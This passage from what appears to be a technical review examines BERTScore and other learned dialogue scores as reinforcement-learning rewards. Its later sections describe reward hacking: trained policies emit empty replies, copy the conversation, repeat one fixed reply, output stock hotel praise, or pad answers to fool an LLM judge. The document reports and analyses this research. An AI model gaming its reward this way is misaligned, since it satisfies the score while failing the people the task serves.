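The size of the run is another reason for doubt. The configuration file sets 200 iterations of 20 generated tokens each, or 4,000 tokens in total, which is between 200 and about 450 replies. With one pass over each batch, this makes about 200 updates at a learning rate of 0.000001. Counted the same way, Huber and colleagues made about 1,000 updates at ten times that rate. A policy can learn to exploit a loophole quickly if it already does so occasionally, but a run this small probably left Flan-T5 close to its supervised starting point.

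Overfitting is more plausible, though the supervised training may have caused it. The organisers cut several overlapping excerpts from each lesson, so a teacher's message could be the reference reply in one excerpt and part of the conversation in another. Tack and colleagues kept such cases out of the test set but divided the remaining excerpts at random into training and development data. A model that had memorised its training text could reproduce some of the development replies.

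Hicke and colleagues knew about the overlap and say they built a validation set without it, but two things suggest that some of it remained. First, the supervised models' BERTScores of 0.94 are near the top of the usual range for roberta-large, which is surprising for a task in which many different replies would be suitable. Second, the researchers say the test result may have been poor because conversations were cut into pieces. They also suggest that the test excerpts may have differed from the training excerpts. The organisers had prioritised longer excerpts, and teacher messages that prompt or support the student, for the test set.

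### A possible change of scorer

Part of the fall in BERTScore, from 0.89 on validation to 0.66 on the test set, may come from a change in the model used to compute the score. The validation score comes from roberta-large, but the test score may come from the organisers' program, which used distilbert-base-uncased. No source states this, but it can be inferred from the published numbers and the competition's rules. Teams received the test excerpts without the teachers' replies, so until the organisers released those replies, a team could get a BERTScore for its test output only by submitting it.

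An average of 0.66 seems too low for roberta-large. In the forum thread *Why this BERTScore has a high precision*, the unrelated sentences "who are you" and "look at the dogs" score 0.86 with that encoder, and random sentences average about 0.83, so even poor replies in English should average more than 0.66. Such a score is ordinary with distilbert-base-uncased. Hugging Face's *Metric Card for BERT Score*, which documents the package that the organisers used, gives 0.74 for "hello world" against "goodnight moon" and 0.57 for another unrelated pair. Flan-T5's two test scores also fall within the leaderboard's ranges, 0.64 to 0.71 for F1 and 0.32 to 0.52 for updown. They are very close to the 0.65 and 0.32 scored by another team's Flan-T5, which had no training on the lessons.

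The main objection comes from GPT-4's test scores. The same table gives GPT-4 0.80 for F1 and 0.70 for updown, but the organisers reported 0.70 for F1 and 0.40 for updown, or 0.52 with the added label. The fall is real if Hicke and colleagues scored both models with the same program; otherwise, the table mixes results from two scoring programs.

In the second case, GPT-4's scores give a rough estimate of how much of Flan-T5's fall the change would explain. GPT-4's updown score is 0.30 lower on the leaderboard than in the team's table (for the version without the label), and Flan-T5's fell by 0.37, so the change would explain most of the fall. The leaderboard and the table use the same updown model, so the difference between their scores for GPT-4 would have to come from details such as how each program laid out the conversation.

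For BERTScore, the change of encoder explains less of the fall. GPT-4's 0.80 corresponds to 0.70 on the leaderboard, and a perfect copy scores 1 with either encoder. If the relation between the two encoders' scores is linear, Flan-T5's validation score of 0.89 would correspond to about 0.84 on the leaderboard, which leaves about 0.18 of the original 0.23 fall unexplained. The relation may not be linear, and GPT-4 provides only one point. But if the estimate is roughly right, Flan-T5 matched the teachers' replies much better on validation than on the test, as we would expect if it had memorised replies. There is little sign that its updown score changed.

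Zhang and colleagues advise anyone who publishes a BERTScore to include a code that identifies the encoder, the layer and the software version. Tack and colleagues gave this code for the leaderboard. If the Cornell table also gave the code for each score, readers could see at once whether the two columns are comparable.

### Equal weights and unequal influence

Weighting the two scores equally in the reward doesn't necessarily give them equal influence on training. A policy learns from differences in reward between replies, so the score that varies more from reply to reply has more effect, whatever its average.

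As an illustration, suppose that BERTScore has a standard deviation of 0.02 across the policy's replies and updown one of 0.15, and that the two vary independently. These spreads are assumptions, since Hicke and colleagues don't report any, but they are realistic ones. Most raw BERTScores with roberta-large lie in a band about 0.10 wide, and the five published updown scores for replies to "I love NLP!" have a standard deviation of about 0.15. With B for BERTScore and U for updown, the reward and its variance are

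R = 0.5 B + 0.5 U

Var(R) = 0.25 · 0.02² + 0.25 · 0.15² = 0.0001 + 0.0056

Updown supplies about 98 percent of the variance and BERTScore about 2 percent.

Adding "teacher:" to GPT-4's replies raised updown by 0.12, which would add 0.06 to this reward. A policy would have to raise BERTScore F1 by 0.12 to gain as much, and that is more than the width of the usual band. Giving BERTScore half the weight would therefore have done little to protect the run against updown's known weaknesses, though the minimum length of nine tokens did rule out a bare "Hello".

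Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove a general version of this for GRPO, the method that compares several replies to one prompt. When a developer adds up several rewards, the correlation between one of them and the advantage A, for large groups of replies, is

Corr(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ · σᵢ)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward (after weighting), σ is the standard deviation of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of its covariances with the other rewards. In the illustration, Xᵢ is zero, and the correlations are 0.13 for BERTScore and 0.99 for updown. Hicke and colleagues used PPO, which the proof doesn't cover, but PPO's advantage also measures how far a reward departs from what was expected, so a similar imbalance is likely.

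If the covariance is positive, so that replies with high updown scores also tend to resemble the teacher's, BERTScore will rise along with updown. If the two scores instead have a correlation of −0.3, BERTScore's correlation with the advantage becomes −0.17, and training will on balance favour replies that are less like the teacher's, even though half of the reward is meant to favour replies that are more like them. A negative relation is possible in tutoring, because the teachers' own replies had low updown scores and GPT-2's updown score fell as its BERTScore rose.

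Ichihara and colleagues observed the problem in translation from English to Japanese. Their reward added BLEURT, a learned score that compares a translation with a reference, to a score for how easy the Japanese is to read. The readability score varied more. Training raised the readability score of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters from 0.67 to 0.90, but lowered its BLEURT score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example in the paper, the trained model avoided difficult Japanese words by writing in simple English. A GPT judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's in only 35.6 percent of cases. The imbalance did less harm to another model, Sarashina. It also lost accuracy and gained readability, but the judge preferred its output to the untrained model's in 66.0 percent of cases.

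To fix this, they normalise each reward within its group before adding them. With this change, Llama's BLEURT score rose slightly to 0.66 and its readability score to 0.69, and the judge preferred its translations 68.8 percent of the time. Sarashina's preference rate rose to 76.8 percent. For the mixture in the illustration, fixed weights of 0.88 for BERTScore and 0.12 for updown would have much the same effect. Baseline rescaling, which multiplies differences in BERTScore by about six, would reduce updown's share of the variance to about 61 percent without changing the weights.

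## Other training runs with BERTScore as reward

Runs outside the BEA 2023 task are more favourable to BERTScore. In two of them, people rated the trained model's replies above a supervised model's. But one used methods that learn from a fixed collection of replies, and the other combined BERTScore with three other rewards, so neither gain came from a policy that learned from BERTScore alone while generating new replies.

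### Suggested replies for service agents

Sodhi and colleagues trained models to suggest replies for customer service agents to send. An agent can use a suggestion that is close enough to what they wanted to say, so a suggestion's quality depends mostly on how close it is to the reply the agent actually wrote. BERTScore therefore suits this task better than open conversation, where a quite different reply may be just as good.

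Their reward, BERTClick, stands in for the agent's decision to click on a suggestion. It is 1 if the BERTScore between the suggestion and the agent's own reply is at least 0.6, and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose 0.6 because replies above it seemed close enough in meaning. Their average BERTScores are between 0.36 and 0.57, far below the usual raw range for roberta-large, so the researchers probably rescaled them. With that encoder, a rescaled score of 0.6 would correspond to a raw score of about 0.93.

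With a threshold, trimming a word to raise the score from 0.70 to 0.72 adds no reward, and an exact copy of the agent's reply gets no more reward than a good paraphrase. The drawback is that a near miss at 0.59 gets zero reward, as nonsense does.

The experiments used three collections of conversations: ABCD (retail customer service), MultiWoz 2.2 (trains, hotels, restaurants and similar enquiries) and TaskMaster-3 (cinema tickets). The main model was DistilGPT2, which has 82 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. After supervised training, it generated five replies at each point in the conversations, and BERTClick scored them together with the agent's real reply. Sodhi and colleagues then compared three ways of continuing the training on this fixed collection:

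- Training on all replies applies teacher forcing to the whole collection, whatever the reward. It serves as a control for the effect of extra training.
- Training on rewarded replies applies teacher forcing only to replies with a reward of 1.
- A Decision Transformer adds a token for the reward to the input while the model learns to write each reply. In use, the developer always supplies the token for a reward of 1, and the model writes the kind of reply that followed this token in training.

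Like Baheti and colleagues' method for DialogRPT, all three methods imitate existing text. Here, a person or the supervised model wrote that text. The researchers also ran PPO, which learns from new replies.

The table gives the average reward, which is also the share of replies that reached the threshold. The first three methods after supervised training used 80 percent of the generated collection.

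| Dataset | Supervised | All replies | Rewarded replies | Decision Transformer | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 0.276 | 0.285 | 0.307 | 0.321 | 0.274 |
| MultiWoz 2.2 | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.179 | 0.171 | 0.147 |
| TaskMaster-3 | 0.446 | 0.450 | 0.453 | 0.460 | 0.452 |

Part of these gains also appeared in the control, which trained on all replies without selecting them by BERTScore. On MultiWoz, the control raised the reward by 0.033, two-thirds of the best method's gain of 0.049. On ABCD, it raised the reward by only 0.009, compared with 0.045 for the best method. With GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), the corresponding gains on ABCD were 0.031 and 0.056. Selecting replies by BERTScore helped, but by less than the full gain over the supervised model.

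On ABCD, the Decision Transformer also raised METEOR from 0.370 to 0.391 and BLEU from 0.135 to 0.155. Neither measure was part of the reward, but both compare the reply with the same reference as BERTScore does, so the gains show only that the replies moved closer to what the agents had written.

### What the annotators saw

Human ratings are better evidence. Five annotators each rated replies to 20 ABCD excerpts, 100 in total, on a scale from 1 to 3.

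| Model | Similarity to the agent's reply | Relevance to the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 1.98 | 2.62 |
| Trained on rewarded replies | 2.27 | 2.78 |
| Decision Transformer | 2.36 | 2.85 |

Both trained models beat the supervised one on both questions. The gains were statistically significant, though only barely for the relevance gain from training on rewarded replies. The relevance ratings matter most here because a reply could get a 3 without resembling the agent's.

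But the guidelines also allowed a 3 for a generic reply such as "please wait one moment" if it fitted the conversation, so the ratings could not show whether training had made the replies blander. The annotators also saw the agent's real reply next to the generated ones, which may have led them to give higher relevance ratings to replies that resembled it.

The printed examples include improvements and faults. In one, the agent has just told a guest-level customer that guests can return purchases within 30 days. The supervised model repeats the rule with the wrong membership level. Both trained models write "Is there anything else I can help you with?", which is sensible and almost identical to the agent's reply but would also suit the end of most service conversations.

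In another example, a customer asks for the departure time and price of a train. The agent's reply, used as the reference, gives 9:24 and 80.8 pounds. The supervised model ignores the question and announces a booking. The Decision Transformer answers the question, but gives 22:40 and 23.60 pounds. It had no timetable, so it had no way to look up the right figures. BERTScore does little to encourage a reply that admits this, because a well-formed sentence with invented numbers shares most of its tokens with the reference.

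To test whether the generated replies contained the right information, Sodhi and colleagues substituted them for the system's replies in MultiWoz conversations and measured how often another model could recover all the details of the customer's request. Its accuracy was 0.565 with the original replies, 0.458 with the supervised model's replies and 0.474 with replies from the model trained on rewarded replies. The gain over the supervised model is small, and the researchers conclude that substantial progress on such measures would require a reward that includes them.

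### PPO with the same reward

PPO made little difference to the reward. On ABCD, the supervised model that PPO started from averaged 0.276, and the PPO model averaged 0.272 after one pass through the data, 0.268 after three and 0.274 after five. PPO beat supervised training on ABCD only on the other measures in the comparison, although Sodhi and colleagues describe it as better on all datasets.

Reward hacking does not seem to have been the problem, because the average reward rose with the KL penalty, from 0.259 at a coefficient of 0.1 to 0.274 at 0.2 and 0.279 at 0.4. If the policy had been exploiting BERTScore, a weaker penalty should have produced a higher reward. Instead, the policy lost reward when it moved further from the supervised model. PPO failed to optimise the score, so the run provides little evidence about how strong optimisation would affect the replies. The annotators also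 did not rate PPO's output.

The threshold may have made learning harder. At first, only about two replies in a batch of 16 on MultiWoz would get a reward of 1, and the other 14 would all get the same reward, however close they were to the threshold. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because PPO gained more on MultiWoz than on the other two datasets. Its average BERTScore there fell slightly, from 0.366 to 0.364, while the share of replies above the threshold rose. Both can happen because a reply already below 0.6 can get worse without lowering its reward.

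Training on new replies from the model can work with BERTScore as the reward. Quark, which repeatedly collects replies from the current model and trains on them with reward tokens, overtook the Decision Transformer by the fifth pass in a test on 20 percent of the ABCD dataset. The difficulty seems to come more from PPO, or from how the researchers set it up, than from the use of new replies.

They also used the scores for re-ranking. Snell and colleagues' implicit language Q-learning estimates the reward that a partly written reply will eventually get. On ABCD, choosing among the supervised model's replies by this estimate, rather than by the model's own probabilities, raised the average reward from 0.251 to 0.285 but lowered METEOR from 0.383 to 0.366. Choosing replies for their predicted BERTScore can therefore lower another measure of similarity to the same reference, even when the candidates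 all come from an ordinary supervised model.

### Counselling replies

Srivastava, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Response-act Guided Reinforced Dialogue Generation for Mental Health Counseling*, combined BERTScore with other rewards. Their system, READER, is a GPT-2 model that predicts what kind of reply should come next, such as a request for information, and generates the reply at the same time. The researchers call this kind of reply a dialogue act. They trained the model with PPO on HOPE, a collection of 212 counselling sessions with about 12,900 utterances, each labelled with one of 12 acts. The reward is

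Reward = λ₁R + λ₂B + λ₃ρ − λ₄D

where R is ROUGE, B is BERTScore, ρ is the output of a dialogue-act classifier, D is the divergence from a reference language model, and the four λ values are adjustable weights.

The classifier can distinguish telling a client something from asking about it, a difference that BERTScore largely misses. BERTScore would rate "You feel anxious at work" and "Do you feel anxious at work?" as very similar because they share most of their words, while a good classifier would put them in different categories. This would be useful in tutoring too, where a question often prompts the student to find an answer that a statement would give away.

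It is unclear which text BERTScore compares the trained model's output with. Srivastava and colleagues write that they compute ROUGE and BERTScore between the outputs of the trained model and the reference language model, pretrained GPT-2. Taken literally, this would reward the policy for staying close to what GPT-2 writes, so BERTScore would act as a second KL penalty. But they also warn that a policy could copy the reference text to maximise ROUGE, which makes more sense if the reference is the human reply.

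BERTScore's influence on training would depend on how much each score varies between replies, as well as on the weights. ROUGE and BERTScore normally lie between 0 and 1, while the classifier's raw outputs have no fixed range. As with BERTScore and updown in the Cornell run, the score that varies most would have the most influence.

Srivastava and colleagues report improvements of 0.82 to 11.53 percent over other systems on METEOR, ROUGE and BERTScore. On Switchboard, a corpus of telephone conversations, the improvements were 0.1 to 9.4 percent. If the reward did use the human replies, two of these three measures are part of it. The researchers also ran a human evaluation and consider its results favourable. However, READER also predicts dialogue acts and is rewarded for following them, so its advantage over other systems can't be credited to BERTScore.

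### Film characters

The most recent of the dialogue systems is also the largest. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters that accepts video as well as text, to speak as film characters. The model takes a clip, describes it, reasons about how the character would react, and then produces one short line of dialogue. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it with supervision on 2,300 worked examples of this format.

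Training with GRPO used four rewards, one each for:

- the required format;
- BERTScore F1 between the spoken line and the reference line;
- agreement between the description and the frames of the video, as measured by CLIP, a model that compares images with text;
- the help that the description and reasoning give in predicting the reference line.

The BERTScore reward used unrescaled scores from a large DeBERTa encoder, limited to between 0 and 1. An empty line scored 0. The lack of rescaling didn't put BERTScore at a disadvantage, because the researchers normalised each reward.

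The reasoning reward also uses the reference line, but differently from BERTScore. A frozen model computes the line's average log-probability per token with and without the policy's description and reasoning in its context, and the reward is the first value minus the second. For example, if the geometric mean probability per token rose from 0.10 to 0.15, the reward would be about 0.41.

A policy could exploit this by writing its intended answer in the reasoning, which would make a similar reference line easier to predict. The researchers therefore remove reasoning sentences that copy from the policy's answer and deduct the share of such sentences from the reward.

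GPT-5-mini scored each line from 0 to 100 on how well it fitted the video, how well it suited the character in that situation, and how natural it sounded. The table compares the supervised model that training started from with models trained on several versions of the reward. The main version weights the format and BERTScore rewards at 1.0 and the video and reasoning rewards at 0.8. The version in the last row weights BERTScore at 1.2 and the other three rewards at 1.0.

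| Version | Fit with video | Fit with character | Naturalness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 70.82 | 66.46 | 72.08 | 69.79 |
| All rewards, main version | 74.25 | 70.37 | 74.78 | 73.13 |
| Without the video reward | 73.03 | 69.71 | 74.57 | 72.44 |
| Without the reasoning reward | 70.92 | 66.53 | 72.24 | 69.90 |
| All rewards, more weight on BERTScore | 71.39 | 67.29 | 72.11 | 70.26 |

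None of the reported runs leaves out BERTScore, so its contribution is unknown. The most informative run dropped the reasoning reward but kept BERTScore and the format and video rewards. Its average was only 0.11 above the supervised model's, which suggests that BERTScore helped very little without the reasoning reward, although it may have added something in combination with it.

Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores in the last row to too much emphasis on similarity with the reference. They compare this run with one in which all four weights were 1.0, which did about as well as the best run. But the relative weights do not fit this explanation, because BERTScore had 1.2 times the weight of either the video or the reasoning reward in the poor run and 1.25 times in the best run.

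Random variation between runs may explain this better, since the main results come from a single training run. If so, the other rows are uncertain too, including the one without the reasoning reward.

Five annotators confirmed the overall improvement by rating lines for 300 test samples. The researchers compared the median ratings of the reward-trained model with those of the supervised model. The reward-trained model won 56 percent of comparisons and lost 22 percent on fit with the video, won 64 and lost 15 percent on fit with the character, and won 40 and lost 28 percent on naturalness. Naturalness is the quality closest to the BERTScore reward, since both concern the spoken line itself, yet it showed the smallest advantage.

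This success does not carry over easily to open conversation. The task requires only one short line, so any tendency of BERTScore to favour brief replies would do little harm. The profile, the clip and the preceding dialogue also limit what the character could say. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the dialogues for about 87 percent of the training samples, so BERTScore mostly measured closeness to another model's lines rather than human ones.

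### A task with one right answer

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (September 2026) tested BERTScore outside dialogue. It trains a model to reconstruct a text of at most 64 tokens from the internal state of another language model that has read it. The reference is the only correct output, so the one-to-many problem of conversation does not arise.

The project used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is preference training and not reinforcement learning. For each input, the model generates eight candidate texts. A reward determines which candidate to treat as preferred, y⁺, and which as rejected, y⁻. Training then minimises

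L = − log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / ρ(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / ρ(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

where x is the internal state, σ is the sigmoid function, π is the model in training, ρ is the model from which training started, and β controls how closely the first stays to the second. The loss falls as the preferred text becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The reward only selects the pairs, so once a pair is chosen, a small difference in BERTScore has the same effect on the loss as a large one.

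Training on BERTScore alone left BERTScore almost unchanged and slightly lowered the main content scores, which are based on a second model's answers to questions about the original using only the reconstructed text. Training on these question-answering scores raised them but lowered BERTScore. In the main comparison of rewards, training on questions about the overall meaning raised the overall-meaning score from 0.254 to 0.363 and the score for details from 0.335 to 0.422, but the match on names and numbers fell from 0.232 to 0.201.

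BERTScore may have failed because the eight candidates scored too similarly. The preferred text might then differ from the rejected one mainly by chance, leaving the model little to learn from the pair. The question-answering scores separate candidates by whether they contain particular information, but that information has only a small effect on BERTScore, which averages over all the tokens.

The fall in BERTScore may have reflected a real decline in the text, because the question-answering rewards also have faults. The project's main reward combined them with a score for matching names and numbers. Over one series of four training rounds with this reward, the score for overall meaning rose from 0.346 to 0.625. But the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats also rose, from 1.5 to 36.6 percent, and the average length grew from 29 to 48 words. A reader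 would find such text worse in some respects, even though it contained more of the original information.

### What the favourable runs have in common

The runs in which people confirmed a gain had fairly predictable references, because service agents follow procedures and a film character has a profile and a scene to react to. But predictable references also leave less for training on the reward to improve. On TaskMaster-3, where the supervised model already had the highest average BERTScore of the three datasets (0.554), the best method raised the reward by only 0.014. ABCD and MultiWoz, which started at 0.404 and 0.366, gained more than three times as much. BERTScore may therefore be most useful when replies are predictable enough for the reference to be a good guide but vary enough in wording that teacher forcing works poorly.

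A moderate threshold can help, at least when a model learns from a fixed collection of replies. Sodhi and colleagues varied the BERTScore required for a reply to be rewarded. As they raised it, the average BERTScore of the trained model's replies rose to a peak and then fell. At a threshold of 0, the model trained on every reply, including poor ones, while at 1 only the agent's own reply qualified and the result was about the same as ordinary teacher forcing. The benefit came from adding paraphrases that were good enough. The same idea helped much less with PPO, so this finding supports using BERTScore to select training examples more than using it to reward newly generated replies.

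Both models also had supervised training on their task before they learned from the reward. T5 and GPT-2 in Huber and colleagues' BEA runs had none, which may explain part of the difference. None of these studies compared models with and without prior supervised training using the same BERTScore reward and data, and Hicke and colleagues' Flan-T5 did badly on the test excerpts despite its supervised training.

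Almost all the evidence on rewards used alongside BERTScore comes from the film project, where the gain nearly disappeared without the reasoning reward. When developers report success with a mixture that includes BERTScore, most of the improvement may come from the other rewards. Only a run that removes BERTScore from the mixture would settle this.

In four of the five dialogue projects, counting the two BEA experiments, researchers measured success at least partly with the score they trained on. Only Wang and colleagues based their main evaluation on other measures. But they gave GPT-5-mini the reference line when it scored the replies, with an instruction to use it for reference only, so its scores may partly reflect the similarity that BERTScore rewards.

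## Reinforcement learning used to expose faults in learned dialogue scores

PPO failed to raise BERTScore in the service conversations, so that experiment couldn't show what a policy does once a learned score is very high. Several other experiments did produce very high learned scores, some by accident and some on purpose. None trained a policy on updown alone, but one attacked DialogRPT's human-vs-machine classifier, and another trained translation models on BERTScore.

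### AutoJudge and the empty reply

Deriu and Cieliebak (2019), in *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement*, built a score called AutoJudge and then tried it as a reward. They let five dialogue systems talk to themselves, starting from 100 Twitter conversations, and paid people to rate the resulting 5,000 turns from 1 to 5. AutoJudge predicts the rating from the conversation and the reply, without a reference:

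score = (cᵀ M r − α) / β

Here c and r are vectors that an existing dialogue model produces for the conversation and the reply, M is a matrix fitted to the ratings, and α and β are constants.

AutoJudge's scores correlated at 0.573 with the ratings of new conversations, and at 0.544 when the replies came from a system it had not learned from. The median correlation between individual raters was lower, at 0.403. When AutoJudge was used for re-ranking, to choose among the five systems' replies, people rated the dialogues 3.47 on average, compared with 3.31 for the best single system.

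Deriu and Cieliebak then trained one of the systems with a policy gradient, using AutoJudge as the reward. The total reward rose from 21.74 to 37.41 over 80 episodes, but the dialogues became incoherent or useless. In the run described in their appendix, the policy ended every reply immediately, so the dialogues were empty. If the total covers ten turns, as in the rated dialogues, AutoJudge scored an empty reply about 3.7 out of 5.

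According to them, AutoJudge could not learn that an empty or endlessly repeated reply is bad because the rated turns included hardly any such replies. They added artificial bad examples to its training data, but its correlation with human ratings fell to 0.50 and reinforcement learning went no better. A minimum reply length, like the one in the BEA runs, would have ruled out the empty reply but not a repeated one.

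### Copying, fixed replies and templates

Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, turned this kind of failure into a test. They trained BlenderBot to maximise one score at a time and examined what it wrote. None of the scores needs a reference reply:

- USR combines a retrieval score, which estimates whether a reply belongs to the conversation, with a word score, which measures how well a language model predicts the reply's words. The researchers tested the two parts and the combination.
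- MAUDE is a learned score for evaluating live conversations.
- ATT (Adversarial Turing Test) is a classifier of human and machine replies that its developers started from a DialogRPT model.
- BlenderLM is a score from BlenderBot's own language model.

They used DailyDialog, EmpatheticDialogues and PersonaChat, and ran every combination of score and dataset ten times, with 7,500 updates per run. Their description of the method includes no KL penalty. Almost every run ended in one of three kinds of behaviour:

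- Copying the conversation. A patient says that the pain began an hour ago, and the doctor asks about recent exercise. The policy, which should answer as the patient, repeats both turns almost word for word. USR's retrieval score for this was 0.9986, where 1 is the maximum.
- A fixed reply. After training on MAUDE, the policy answered a remark about a business meeting with "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" It gave the same answer to almost everything else in DailyDialog. MAUDE scored it 0.9901.
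- A template with copied words. Someone says that a presentation went well and that being prepared gave them confidence. The policy denies having gained confidence and adds, "i'm sorry to hear that. what do you mean by that?" The combined USR score was 9.068, while human replies in that dataset averaged 7.611.

The table shows the results for PersonaChat. The "Trained policy" column gives the average score in the best of the ten runs, and the "Copied conversation" column gives the score for repeating the conversation.

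| Score | Correlation with human ratings | Human replies | Trained policy | Copied conversation | Main behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, retrieval | 0.605 | 0.927 | 1.00 | 0.925 | fixed reply |
| USR, words | 0.303 | 0.267 | 0.84 | 0.794 | fixed reply |
| USR, combined | 0.585 | 7.512 | 7.70 | 8.933 | copying |
| ATT | −0.099 | 0.0024 | 0.77 | 0.0001 | fixed reply |
| MAUDE | 0.357 | 0.951 | 0.98 | 0.898 | fixed reply |
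| BlenderLM | 0.266 | 0.153 | 0.41 | 0.223 | fixed reply |

Across all three datasets, the trained policy scored higher than human replies in 17 of 18 cases. For DailyDialog and EmpatheticDialogues, the published figures for human replies match those of a retrieval model on five of the six scores. This may be a copying error, so PersonaChat gives the safest comparison. The label "fixed reply" fits only loosely in the rows for BlenderLM and ATT. The most common reply made up only about 1 percent of the output with BlenderLM and 14 percent with ATT, although ATT's policy kept producing the same few tokens in different orders.

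The policy averaged below human replies in only one of the 18 cases, the combined USR score on DailyDialog (7.65 against 7.90). Deriu and colleagues describe this score as apparently more resistant to exploitation than the others, partly because the templates they extracted by hand scored below human replies on two datasets. But on EmpatheticDialogues, the policy averaged 8.67 and the extracted template only 7.24, so the extraction seems to have lost much of what made the replies score well. Copying the conversation also scored between 8.9 and 9.6 on all three datasets, well above human replies. The policy had failed to find the best exploit on DailyDialog, and another training run might find it.

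ATT was the only score that did not rate plain copying highly, but the policy trained to maximize it produced strings of exclamation marks, asterisks and repeated words, many of them swear words, as replies for PersonaChat and DailyDialog. On DailyDialog, the most frequent of these strings scored 0.435, while human replies averaged 0.0006.

The retrieval and combined USR scores both rewarded copying, even though their correlations with human ratings of ordinary replies were between 0.52 and 0.61, about as high as AutoJudge's.

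One run shows how the policy gets stuck. As the average reward rose from 0.78 to 0.92, the share of identical replies rose from zero to 94 percent, and BlenderBot's language-model loss fell from about 4 to 0.5. The policy had come to put so much probability on one next token that it rarely sampled any other. Good replies would then seldom appear in its samples, even if the score would have rewarded them.

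These experiments were designed to find failures, and the tables report only the highest-scoring run from each set of ten. The results therefore don't show how often a shorter run with a KL penalty would fail in the same way.

### An attack on DialogRPT's classifier

Deriu and colleagues tested neither DialogRPT nor BERTScore. The closest evidence on DialogRPT comes from the development of ATT, which has the same lead author as DialogRPT. Gao and colleagues started with DialogRPT's human-vs-machine classifier and trained a generator to score higher on it. They then retrained the classifier on the generator's output, reset the generator to its original state and repeated the attack.

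When the generator had only the human-vs-machine score to raise, it found a pattern that fooled the classifier in most conversations and took little notice of what anyone had said. Gao and colleagues therefore added human-vs-rand, the DialogRPT model of relevance, and used the geometric mean of the two:

s = √( s(human-vs-machine) · s(human-vs-rand) )

The geometric mean of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.3, while the plain average in the BEA formula would give 0.5. Early generators still fooled the combined score. When asked "Why does anything exist?", one replied in mock-biblical English that began "Thou doth not know Jesus his brother".

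The original human-vs-machine classifier did badly against the adversarial generators. On the hardest one, it scored the human reply higher in only 51.8 percent of pairs, barely above chance, compared with 85.3 percent for ATT. Most of these generators were trained against retrained versions of the classifier, so a policy trained against the original could probably lower its accuracy further. The original classifier did much better against a system that repeats a turn from the conversation, scoring the human reply higher in 97.7 percent of pairs. Human-vs-rand is likely to be much weaker against that system, because Gao and colleagues expected it to rate copied turns as highly relevant.

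Retraining made ATT harder to exploit for the generators it was retrained against, but Deriu and colleagues then exploited it with a different dialogue model. Their test put ATT at a disadvantage because it was trained on Reddit, and its scores on PersonaChat didn't agree with human ratings even before the attack. A developer who uses DialogRPT for tutoring has the same mismatch between training data and use.

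The evidence that updown would fail in the same way is indirect. It is a learned, reference-free score like those that failed, and it was never trained on broken text. A dialogue model trained to maximize updown seems most likely to fail by always giving the same reply, since "Hello" already got the best updown score in the BEA 2023 task. It is less certain that the model would learn to copy, because updown hardly measures relevance.

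### Scores that use a human reply

BERTScore compares each reply with a reference that changes from one conversation to the next, so it is harder for a model to keep scoring well by repeating one reply. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether comparison with a reference is enough to prevent this kind of repetition. The study trained translation models on several scores separately, each time starting from a model with ordinary supervised training.

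BLEURT learned from human ratings of translations, but it still gave high scores to bad ones. An English-to-German model trained with BLEURT as its reward began to translate unrelated sentences as praise for a hotel's location and staff. Two nearly identical versions of this text made up more than a third of its 3,003 test translations. BLEURT gave one of them 0.87 even when the reference was just "123". A German-to-English model trained with another learned score, BARTScore, repeated "Mallorca!" over and over.

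Training on BERTScore caused no such collapse. The score peaked within 50 to 300 updates in all six translation directions, and other measures stayed stable or rose slightly. When the model trained on BLEURT and produced the hotel text, its BERTScore fell below zero, which on the rescaled version means less similar to the reference than a random sentence. The difference is probably that BERTScore matches individual tokens, while BLEURT gives one overall score that a strange sentence can distort.

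Combining BERTScore with BLEURT also prevented the collapse. The output was as varied as the human translations, and almost no sentence occurred twice. This supports pairing BERTScore with a vulnerable score such as updown, as long as BERTScore has enough influence on the total, which it probably lacked in the Cornell run.

Such faults are easier to expose in translation, however, because a single sentence can't resemble many references. In conversation, a vague reply can be moderately close to many of them, and Huber and colleagues' T5 drifted towards "yes!" and "OK!". Yan and colleagues also point out that comparing scores can't reveal a fault they all share.

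A dialogue reward can be unreliable even when it compares replies with a human reference. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on DailyDialog. The model wrote 16 replies for each conversation, and another copy of the same model compared them with the human reply, giving each up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information in the human reply.

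The average reward rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the policy could reason before answering. But when two annotators compared both versions' replies with human replies on 100 samples, neither version won a single comparison. The model had won 36.5 percent of its comparisons before training, and a version with ordinary supervised training won 47.25 percent.

Gandhi and colleagues report that the policy raised the judge's scores by writing very long replies, restating details of the conversation, asking needless questions, copying recent turns, and offering several alternative replies in parentheses. Filters and a reward for suitable length stopped some of these behaviors but led to others.

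Most of the tricks would work on any judge that checks whether the human reply's content is present but doesn't penalise additions, which resembles using BERTScore recall without precision. A list of alternatives in parentheses could also raise BERTScore recall, since one of them might match, but the unmatched tokens would lower precision. F1 should resist this kind of padding better than the judge did, although it still leaves an incentive to write very little.

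The judge was also a small model. The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive for Gandhi and colleagues to use in training. They had chosen the judge's two criteria because Opus's scores on them correlated above 0.5 with human ratings, and the small model's scores correlated to a similar degree with Opus's. As with AutoJudge and USR, moderate agreement on ordinary replies was little help in predicting what training would produce.

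### Quality scores added to task success

Learned scores can also do harm without any obvious exploit. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?*, trained a booking assistant together with a simulated customer. The basic reward was 1 if the conversation met all of the customer's goals and 0 otherwise. This raised the success rate but made the language worse, so they added one of two learned measures of quality:

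R = success + 0.1 / S

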